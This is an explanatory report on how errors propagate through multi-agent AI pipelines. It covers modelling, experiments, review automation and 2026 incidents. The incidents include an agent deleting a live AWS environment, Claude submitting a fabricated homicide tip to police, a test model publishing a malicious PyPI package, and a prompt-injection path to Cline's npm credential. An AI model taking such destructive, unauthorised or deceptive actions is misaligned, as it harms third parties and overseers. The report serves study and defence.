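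The agents would also need to know which text to follow when the two differ. If the manager later extended the limit to 24 months, an agent that went back to the original message would delete accounts the manager had decided to keep. Sun and colleagues suggest recording each change and the reason for it, which would let a later agent tell a deliberate decision from an accidental loss.

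## How far does an error travel along a chain of agents?

Each agent added to a chain may introduce a mistake, but it may also fix one that an earlier agent made. Whether errors build up depends on how often each happens.

### A simple model

Let *e* be the chance that a step corrupts correct work and *r* the chance that it repairs faulty work. If a share *x* of the work is faulty before a step, the faulty share afterwards is

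*x* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *x*) × *e*.

The part before the plus sign is faulty work that the step fails to repair, and the part after it is correct work that the step corrupts. Suppose all the work is correct at the start and *e* is 5%:

| Steps | Faulty share with no repair | Faulty share if each step repairs 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
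| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |

Without repair, almost everything eventually becomes faulty. If steps also repair errors, the faulty share levels off at *e* / (*e* + *r*), where each step repairs as much as it corrupts. Here that is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%.

The share of faulty work falls along a chain if it starts above its long-run level. If the first agent got 40% of its work wrong, the next two steps would lower the faulty share to 35% and then to about 31%. The same agents can therefore raise or lower the faulty share, depending on the quality of the work they receive.

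Halving *e* and doubling *r* both lower the long-run share of faulty work from 20% to 11%. But after five steps, the share is 8.0% if *e* is halved and 10.6% if *r* is doubled. Preventing mistakes helps more in a short chain because early steps have few mistakes to repair.

The model assumes that work is either right or wrong and that every step has the same *e* and *r*. It also assumes that a mistake stays equally easy to repair along the chain, and that one agent missing it doesn't change the next agent's chance of catching it. This last assumption fails when errors are correlated. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the version of the model without repair, but treats it as a rough upper limit because later agents can partly compensate for earlier ones.

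The assumption that every step does equal damage failed clearly in an experiment by Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and had five agents, running on small open models, summarise them in turn. When the same model did every step, 74.7% of the claims kept their meaning after one step. At that rate, 23% would have kept it after five steps, but 62.7% did. Perhaps a model changes a text less when the text is already in that model's style.

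When five different models took turns rewriting the text, 31.3% of the claims kept their meaning. More than half of the loss came at the fourth step, where Mistral 7B's rewrite lowered the share from 79.3% to 41.6%. An average error rate would not show how much of the loss came from that one step.

### Wrong numbers in financial reports

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed known mistakes through a chain of four GPT-4o mini agents. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned them into a report, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text.

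Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing most of them by 15% to 40%. In their example, they change Boeing's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the growth to supply problems, and the Reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent.

They then tested how many of the errors GPT-4o could detect at each stage without seeing the filings. For comparison, they used a program that matched the numbers against correct values:

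| Text checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The errors became harder to find as they changed form. To check a growth rate, a reader needs the two figures behind it, and the Writer may have left one out.

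But some errors may have become undetectable because they were no longer in the text. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 60.7% of the altered numbers remained in the final report. The others had disappeared or changed form. A program that looks for numbers cannot distinguish a wrong figure the Writer dropped from one it reworded as "costs rose sharply".

Singh and Pawar also placed a number-matching check at each of the three hand-offs. They calculated that 24.6% of errors escaped the first check, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted 10.6% of errors surviving all three checks, compared with 16.2% in the experiment.

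But these rates describe all 346 errors, not just those that earlier checks missed, so multiplying them is not valid. The three checks together caught 76.9%, 1.5 points more than the first check alone. The later two caught only about five of the 85 errors that the first had missed. All three matched numbers in the same way, so a figure in an unexpected unit could get past all of them.

The 89.3% also overstates how hard errors are to detect in prose, because only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text by the third check. Dividing each check's detections by the errors still present gives rough detection rates of 78%, 74% and 43%. By this estimate, errors became only slightly harder to detect when the figures were turned into calculations, but much harder to detect in the written report.

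### Chains in which errors decline

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors became less severe on average along the chain of agents. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B wrote about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers and wrote an improved version.

The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more false or unsupported content. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. The average fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over 250 chains of three agents, and from 0.413 to 0.345 over 250 chains of two. The researchers also planned to test chains of five and seven agents, but the results cover only two and three.

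The chains both repaired and worsened individual claims:

| What happened to a claim at a hand-off | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed the same | 21.3% |
| The error became less serious | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The error became more serious | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Other changes | 1.6% |

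These shares leave out correct claims that stayed correct, so they cannot be used to calculate *e*. They help explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains while the error score improved. An agent can lower its error score by deleting a doubtful claim or making it vaguer, but neither change necessarily makes the answer more accurate.

The choice of final model also mattered. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and LLaMA last, because LLaMA's average score equals the final score of the three-agent chains. When Jamshidi and colleagues tested all six orders separately, final scores ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last, and the chains ending in GPT-5.3 had the highest factual accuracy. A single agent that could look up documents had an accuracy of 0.798 or 0.815 (the paper gives both figures), higher than the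 main three-agent chain.

### Chains, stars and meshes

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of arranging agents, using six popular toolkits for building multi-agent systems. In a chain, the agents work in sequence. In a star, a central agent hands out tasks and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent reads every message.

The researchers gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many of the group's three or four agents came to rely on it. With five of the toolkits, every agent did. With LangChain, where the agents ran in a chain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some groups included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

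This was a severe test because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false statement in an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result, except with one combination of toolkit and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. An issue filed by a planning agent is more like an instruction than a passing remark, so a mistaken issue might spread as easily as the notice did.

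In the two star-shaped groups, a false notice given to the central agent spread to every agent. When a worker received it instead, the spread averaged 9.7% in one group and 15.9% in the other, because the central agent usually didn't pass it on.

Xie and colleagues' model of this process has a recovery rate like *r*, but the chance of picking up an error depends on how many messages contain it. If each such message has a chance *β* of persuading its reader, an agent that reads *k* of them adopts the error with probability

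1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ.

In a test with five agents, the best-fitting value of *β* was 0.92 for a chain, 0.67 for a star and 0.37 for a mesh. A single message had the least influence in the mesh, but an agent there that read the error in four messages would still adopt it 84% of the time.

The fitted recovery rate was at most 2.5% per round, but this test does not measure how often agents would correct a real mistake. The "error" was a random codeword with no meaning, so the agents had nothing to disagree with.

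The researchers also derived a rule that an error will spread early on when *β* × *ρ* exceeds the recovery rate. The spectral radius, *ρ*, measures how strongly the connections between agents loop back on themselves. For five agents, it is 4 in a mesh and 2 in a star. It is 0 in a one-way chain, where nothing loops back, so the rule predicts no early growth there. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The rule is more useful for groups in which agents read one another's replies.

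### Predicting the group from its members

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use measurements of individual agents to predict how errors spread. They tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six layouts, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh. The main task was to answer questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

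The researchers ran each agent with and without an error in its input and measured how much its output changed. To predict the effect on the final answer, they multiplied these responses along each path between agents and added the results. For example, if three agents in a row pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of a change, 36% of it reaches the end. If another path carries 20% of the original change, the total is 56%. The full method tracks four kinds of error at once, because one kind can turn into another.

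The predictions ranked the set-ups well. Their correlation with the measured rankings averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the agents in between. They were much less accurate about how much the text would change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. The method doesn't predict how often the answer will be wrong, so a team could use it to find its most fragile set-up, but not to estimate how many faults will reach users.

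Yu, Lu and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received false information, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it. The drop also depended on the layout. With the 14-billion-parameter model and false information in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with feedback between agents.

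### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | How the error began | What later agents could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Altered number in the first output | Only the previous agent's text | 61% still present at the end without checks |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Models' own mistakes | The question and all earlier answers | Error score fell by about a third |
| Xie and colleagues | False notice in an agent's instructions | Messages from some or all of the others | 89% to 100% of agents relied on it |
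| Yu, Lu and colleagues | False information given to one agent or to all | Other agents' messages, and correct information if only one was affected | Accuracy fell by 2–4 or 16–27 points |

Chain length explains little of this, since all four studies used small groups. Whether the agents could notice the error probably explains more. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could return to the question and compare earlier answers, and they wrote about well-known subjects. A later agent in Singh and Pawar's chain had no way to know what Boeing's costs had been.

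The studies also counted different things. Singh and Pawar, and Xie and colleagues, followed one known error and did not count new mistakes. In the simple model, a single error survives *n* steps with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls as *n* rises, even when the total number of errors grows. Jamshidi and colleagues scored everything in the answer, and their first agent made enough mistakes to leave plenty of room for improvement.

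### Do stronger models repair more?

Stronger models often notice more errors. When Singh and Pawar asked five models to find the altered numbers in the Researcher's output, the results ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. They argue that skill alone can't close the remaining gap, because a cost figure that is 13% too high may look normal to someone without the filings. That seems right for facts the model doesn't know, though a newer model might remember the figure or look it up.

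*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) found a larger difference between models. The researchers wrote sets of web pages about invented subjects, in which several pages repeated a claim from a single unreliable source. GPT-4o presented the claim as established in 72% of cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did, although they accepted 79% to 96% of similar claims that had independent sources. But when the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the links between pages revealed the shared source, Sonnet usually accepted the claim, which suggests that its earlier result had depended partly on the wording.

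Better models do not help much when every agent starts with the same false information. In Yu, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every layout, but groups using it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. Part of that loss occurred because the best model had more correct answers to lose.

Agents don't always use the evidence available to correct a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by agent systems. For one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error. The study included only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence.

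### When a claim loses its source

An agent can judge a source correctly but pass on the claim without that judgement. Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess the 100 claims that rested on an unreliable source, and it labelled 97 correctly. Another step then answered questions using only GPT-4o's written summaries, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When the researchers attached GPT-4o's labels to the summaries, the number fell to three.

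Cao and Dou tested a fuller record, which listed each claim's source, evidence, support status and history. When the same model did all five steps, about 97% of the claims kept their meaning, compared with 62.7% without the record. Part of this gain may have come from the record's format, which may have encouraged the agents to copy claims instead of rewriting them. The claims were still unsupported, but a later reader could see from the record that nobody had verified them.

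The ordinary software that runs the agents can also lose sources before they reach the next agent. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how this software shortens long results before the model reads them and drops old parts of the conversation. The software can also stop an agent before it has passed on what it found.

### Where to place a check

Singh and Pawar conclude that checks belong at the hand-offs between agents, and that the one after the first agent matters most. When they ran their checks at every hand-off, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when they ran the same kind of check only at the end.

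But the final check could only flag errors, and no later agent corrected them, so errors were bound to survive at close to the 60.7% rate seen without a check. A team that sent flagged reports back for correction would do better. The number-matching program found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's version. That is a fairer indication of what a final check might achieve, although real teams seldom have a list of correct values to match against.

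Singh and Pawar also planted every error in the first agent's output, which favours an early check. Suppose instead that each of four agents adds five errors per 100 reports and no error disappears. At the program's detection rates, a check after the first agent would catch 4.6 of the 20 errors, and a check after the last agent would catch about 13.4. If all 20 errors came from the first agent, the early check would catch 18.4.

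A team that can run only one check should therefore find out where its serious errors begin. In the invented example of the inactive accounts, the team should have checked the planning agent's issue. If a program turns good instructions into faulty code, the check should come later.

An error can be hard to trace because it may become visible only much later. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. The agent whose work looks worst may only have inherited the problem. When Yu, Lu and colleagues deliberately disabled an agent, choosing the agent whose output changed most identified the disabled one 43% of the time. Their method, which subtracted the changes each agent had inherited, identified it 77% of the time.

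Agents that keep notes between tasks need a check before they save anything. According to *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors in stored memory can persist over several exchanges, and repairing the memory works better than repairing only the later conversation. If an agent has wrongly saved "inactive means no login for 12 months", correcting one issue leaves the mistake in memory, where it can affect the next issue.

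A check also has to be able to stop an error. Xie and colleagues tested a safeguard that compared each claim with earlier, confirmed ones and blocked any that conflicted. When they planted false claims, a version that checked claims but didn't block them kept the final result clean in 3.1% of runs, hardly more than the 2.2% with no safeguard.

### Claims and package versions

An agent's mistaken claim can spread much like a faulty package release, reaching people who never examined it. But developers have much better tools for following a package:

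| | Faulty package version | Agent's mistaken claim |
|---|---|---|
| How to identify it | Name and version number | Often only by its meaning |
| What each step receives | The same code | A new wording, calculation or program |
| How to find who relies on it | Search lock files and dependency lists | Read the messages, if anyone kept them |
| How to avoid changes | Pin a version | Keep the original text with the claim |
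| How to correct it | Publish a new version that others can install | Correct every text and action based on it |

Projects that depend on the date package can install a corrected version without knowing what went wrong. There is no similar way to distribute a corrected claim, so if the manager explains that some customers never log in, someone still has to find every issue, test and description that repeats the old rule.

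Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Ten agents' reports may all depend on one mistaken message without showing that they share a source. In software, a lock file shows that ten parts of a project use the same version of a package, so nobody would count them as ten independent tests of it. In a mesh, repeating the error also makes the next agent more likely to accept it.

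Agents do have one advantage over software packages. A later agent might notice that an invoice is due before it was issued, whereas a package cannot detect that a dependency has started numbering its months from 0. Tests can also help catch errors once a claim becomes code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can check software, so errors surface quickly, whereas in long-term planning early errors compound over later steps.

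Tests do not always catch an error before other agents build on it. *ChainSWE* (2026) had coding agents fix several related bugs in the same project, one after another. If an early fix left out something a later one needed, the later fix could fail or break working code. Giving the agent a longer history of its work could not undo this, because the fault was already in the code.

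## What have failures in working pipelines looked like?

Four incidents that became public in 2026 left enough of a record to trace. In each one, an agent's work led to an action in a live system with no effective check in between. Researchers who plant an error can follow it from step to step, but failures in ordinary use have to be reconstructed afterwards, often from statements by companies with a reputation to protect.

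### An interruption at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, gave a problem to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a senior AWS employee as saying the engineers let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention".

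Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error:

| | Financial Times sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro's decision to delete the environment | Misconfigured access controls |
| Extent | A customer-facing system, for 13 hours | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other outages involving AI tools | At least one more | None at AWS |

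Amazon's AI reportedly took down Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers what they are spending. Amazon disputes this, and called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false" (Slashdot, *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down By Its AI*).

The two explanations of the cause are compatible, since the engineer's permissions could have made the deletion possible and Kiro could still have chosen it. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions could allow the deletion in each case, but an engineer with the same access might not have decided to delete a live system to fix it.

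Asking for permission helps only if the person who answers understands what the action will do. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, although users can change which actions it may take. If that is right, somebody either approved the deletion or had allowed such actions in advance.

Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" ("production" means the systems customers use). The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. These details matter because at Bashi AI, an agent using a colleague's account could supply the approval.

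Conventional automation can do more damage than this. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also describes a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. Engadget also reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its AI coding tool. Such a goal may encourage engineers to give the tool work they would otherwise do themselves.

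### From an issue to a release at Cline

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, the JavaScript registry. On 21 December 2025, the company added an automated job in which an AI agent sorted the issues filed in its public project. Any GitHub user could file an issue, so strangers could write some of the text the agent read. An agent may mistake instructions in such text for instructions from its operator, a weakness security researchers call prompt injection.

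The agent that sorted issues could also run commands, and Cline had not fully separated its job from the one that published new releases. An outsider who misled the agent could therefore reach the credential that Cline used to publish on npm.

A security researcher reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and made it public on 9 February. Cline responded within 30 minutes. It removed the sorting job but did not revoke the publishing credential, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

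npm accepted the release because the credential was valid. The new version contained one added script, which installed a second program, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), quoted by skybrian-links (2026), calls OpenClaw a legitimate open-source project and puts the exposure at about eight hours.

The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release at 11:40 UTC, according to a report listed by the AI Incident Database, which collects published accounts of AI failures. That was 14 minutes after publication, but Cline didn't publish a corrected version for more than seven hours after that. Developers download the package about 90,000 times a week, so an even rate would mean roughly 4,300 downloads in eight hours.

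Cline reported that the attacker delivered no malicious code and did not reach users' data. The harm was small only because the attacker chose to install a legitimate program. Cline revoked the credential and changed how it proves to npm that a release is genuine.

The February fix failed because Cline repaired the faulty step without dealing with what might already have passed through it. The same problem arises when a team corrects a mistaken issue but leaves the mistake in an agent's memory.

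### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. No person saw the tasks before the model acted on them.

One of the pages described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form on 18 July.

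Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but the list did not mention forms in general. A person would probably have seen that the same reasoning ruled out submitting an invented murder tip, but the model had no rule against it. The police form accepted the tip because it allowed anonymous submissions. Requiring a name might have stopped this tip, but it could also put off frightened witnesses.

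The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it for investigation. That prevented most of the possible harm, but spam screening filters out unwanted messages and cannot establish whether a tip is true. A false tip that looked more ordinary might have reached a detective.

The spam label also meant that nobody had a reason to look at the message again. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in the site's records. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier reviews of test records had focused on cybersecurity tests, and this was an ordinary web task.

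Police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic reports that it shared the finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that the two sides also met on 8 October, which may explain the difference. Either way, detection took up most of the almost 12-week delay, which the police called "unacceptable".

They also disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases that "had minimal real-world impact". Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The police objected that it presented invented information as though it came from someone who knew about a homicide. A detective who received the tip would have had to do the same work whatever the model's purpose was.

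*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic attributes its models' unwanted form submissions mostly to ambiguous instructions or to faulty test set-ups that kept the model from using dummy forms.

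### Changes after the tip

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Adding forms to the list of forbidden actions might not have prevented the next mistake, which could have involved something else missing from the list. Anthropic also stopped running some public tests, moved others offline and began correcting training tasks that reward a model for working around restrictions.

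Anthropic built software to detect and block these actions, and in tests the software blocked every case in the company's report. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about new cases because Anthropic already knew about the ones it tested.

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the White House would require AI companies to report and correct security incidents. The announcement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan. It is also unclear whether "security incidents" would include the false tip, because the model did not break into anything and used a public form as the form's designers intended. A reporting duty would not have shortened the 72 days, because a company can report only what it has found.

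### A package that a security scanner ran

In another of Anthropic's tests, the evaluation itself let an error spread outside the test. Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The model then wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malicious code. When its scanner ran the package, the code obtained credentials and used them to reach more of the company's systems.

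Every step relied on an assumption that nobody had checked. The test's designers assumed that the model had no connection. PyPI distributed the package to anyone who asked for it, and the scanner ran it because it is designed to run unfamiliar packages. Woodruff's defence of cooldowns depends on such scanners, but they can run new releases safely only if a package cannot reach anything valuable from inside the scanner.

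Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check the company added after its summer incidents. If a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries to break out of a test, a monitoring program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a scan of the registry, which can begin only after the upload, such a check would act beforehand.

### How often do such failures happen?

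The few publicised incidents show that failures are possible and how they can unfold, but not how often they happen. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many times similar pipelines ran without failing. The AI Incident Database doesn't fill this gap, because it depends on published accounts. Its entry for Cline draws on Cline's own post-mortem and on reports by security companies, which look for suspicious releases. Few people look for a wrong business rule in a company's private code, so the database is likely to miss such errors.

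These incidents are therefore probably skewed towards events that are easy to notice, such as an outage, an unauthorised release or a message to the police. None of the four resembles the invented example of the inactive accounts, where the work looked right and passed every check. Such errors could be rare, or common but seldom traced to an agent. Most errors that a reviewer or a test stopped are also not publicised, so public incidents cannot be used to estimate what share of errors the checks catch.

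Anthropic has come closest to a systematic count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searches of its own records for cases in which Claude broke into outside systems, including the PyPI case. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while preparing records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident there. It then searched far more widely:

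| Transcripts | Number | Incidents found | One incident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,000 | 3 | 47,000 |
| Wider search, all transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 120 million |
| Wider search, only those that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 4 | 2.3 million |

The rate varies more than 2,500-fold depending on which transcripts are included. The lowest rate is hardly meaningful, since the 481 million transcripts include many tasks in which the model may have had no way to reach an outside system. The four incidents were also not independent, because they all happened in tests that the same outside partner built with the same kind of misconfiguration.

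The search could also have missed cases. An automated first stage chose the 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the work of other Claude models, so their errors may be correlated. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But the search targeted break-ins of similar or greater severity, and Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before the company discovered the police tip.

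The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded a much higher figure of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One run can include several actions, so the share of runs that went wrong may be below 16%. The institute was also testing the models' hacking abilities, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that sort issues or fix bugs.

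To measure its own failure rate, a company could have someone closely examine a random sample of its agents' finished tasks, whether or not anything seemed wrong. It would also need to keep the records long enough. Bashi AI's transcripts lasted about 30 days, so they would have been gone before anyone looked for a message sent 72 days earlier.

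## Which checks limit the spread of errors, and what do they cost?

Cooldowns can keep out bad dependency releases, and a check at a hand-off can stop a mistaken claim before other agents build on it. But the code that agents write still needs review, and agents now write more than people have time to read. Some companies let software approve the safer changes so that people can review the rest.

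### How Meta approves changes without a person

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge a code change without human review. Meta built it because each developer was submitting 51% more changes than a year earlier, and people were reviewing a shrinking share of them within 24 hours. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents.

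Many of the changes come from RACER, an agent that follows runbooks, saved instructions for particular jobs such as removing unused code. In one mode, RACER finds problems on Meta's code-quality dashboards, creates the tasks, writes the changes and assigns reviewers. About 3,000 of its changes reached the codebase each week, 59% without a person revising them. RADAR can replace the human reviewer too, so a problem can be found and its fix merged without anyone reading the change.

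A change from a RACER runbook goes through several checks:

1. The runbook needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in live systems), few reverts, few rejections by people, and a minimum number of merged changes.
2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that affects financial reporting, and anything that needs extra reviews.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Normally only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record.
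4. A review agent reads the code and sorts each part of the change into categories such as documentation, added tests or possible bugs. It accepts the change only if every part is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. Conventional automated checks validate the change before the merge.

If a change fails any of these checks, a person reviews it. An approved change waits for a set time before merging, so a person can still reject it. Meta applies different rules to changes from other sources. A program that makes the same fixed edit everywhere can skip the risk score and the review agent, because Meta has already reviewed the program. By default, Meta lets through only the safest 5% of changes written by people.

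Each runbook also has a daily cap, set between 10 and 2,000 changes. Suppose a runbook starts making a mistake in 2% of its changes and nobody notices for three days. It adds three faulty changes to the codebase if its cap is 50, and 120 if its cap is 2,000.

Meta raises the cap for runbooks with good records, but a short clean record is weak evidence that a runbook is safe at the higher cap. A runbook that causes an incident in 1% of its changes has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 changes without one. At 2,000 changes a day, it would cause about 20 incidents a day.

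### Are RADAR's changes safer because of RADAR?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues do not give separate figures for changes by agents and by people.

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail anyway, so these figures do not show that it reviews code better than people do. In Adams and colleagues' example of what the risk model aims to do, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 changes cause an incident. The 1,000 flagged changes cause 60 incidents, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 cause 40, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident, even if the same people review both groups equally well. RADAR is usually stricter than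 this and also applies other filters, so selection could explain the whole gap.

Selection could even hide an increase in incidents. If human review of the same changes would have led to a hundredth of the usual incident rate, RADAR's rate of a fiftieth would be twice as high.

The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge. A change that never merges cannot cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, its rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times the published rates.

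At one point, Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they report only overall revert and incident rates, not separate rates for before and after the limit was relaxed. To measure RADAR's effect, Meta could send a random few per cent of the changes that pass every check to human reviewers, then compare what happens to both groups after the merge. The comparison might take months because incidents among such changes are rare, though RADAR's volume of up to 25,000 reviews a day would help.

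RADAR would probably have asked a person to review the invented program that deletes inactive accounts, since its review agent has to confirm that no business rule needing human judgement has changed. That person would still have needed to know about the customers who never log in.

### Which practices help reviewers?

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at Microsoft what helped them. They interviewed 24, most of whom reviewed a lot of code, and then collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI wrote code, and 22% found it easier. Thirty-five percent said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

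The survey listed 14 practices apart from AI review, including these:

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
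| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| The company holds meetings or sends messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The two most popular practices both give the author more work before the review starts. The ranking favours common practices, though. Only 12% of respondents had come across training, but almost as many put it in their top two, so it may be more useful than its rank suggests. However, respondents who had seen only two practices had little choice about which to pick.

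These are also opinions about what helped. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any of the practices led reviewers to catch more faults, and only 9% of the people they invited gave usable responses.

Documentation would have helped more than the other practices in the inactive-accounts example. With a note that some customers connect only through their own software, the planning agent could have corrected its mistake before writing the issue, or the reviewer could have caught it later.

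### Why AI review did not ease the load

Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, with 78% reporting better reviews and 68% faster ones. But those who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not.

Newman and colleagues suspect the workload leads people to use AI, not the other way round. One interviewee built a review agent after realising code review could take eight hours a day. The survey compared different people at a single point in time, so it cannot show how much worse off AI users would have been without it.

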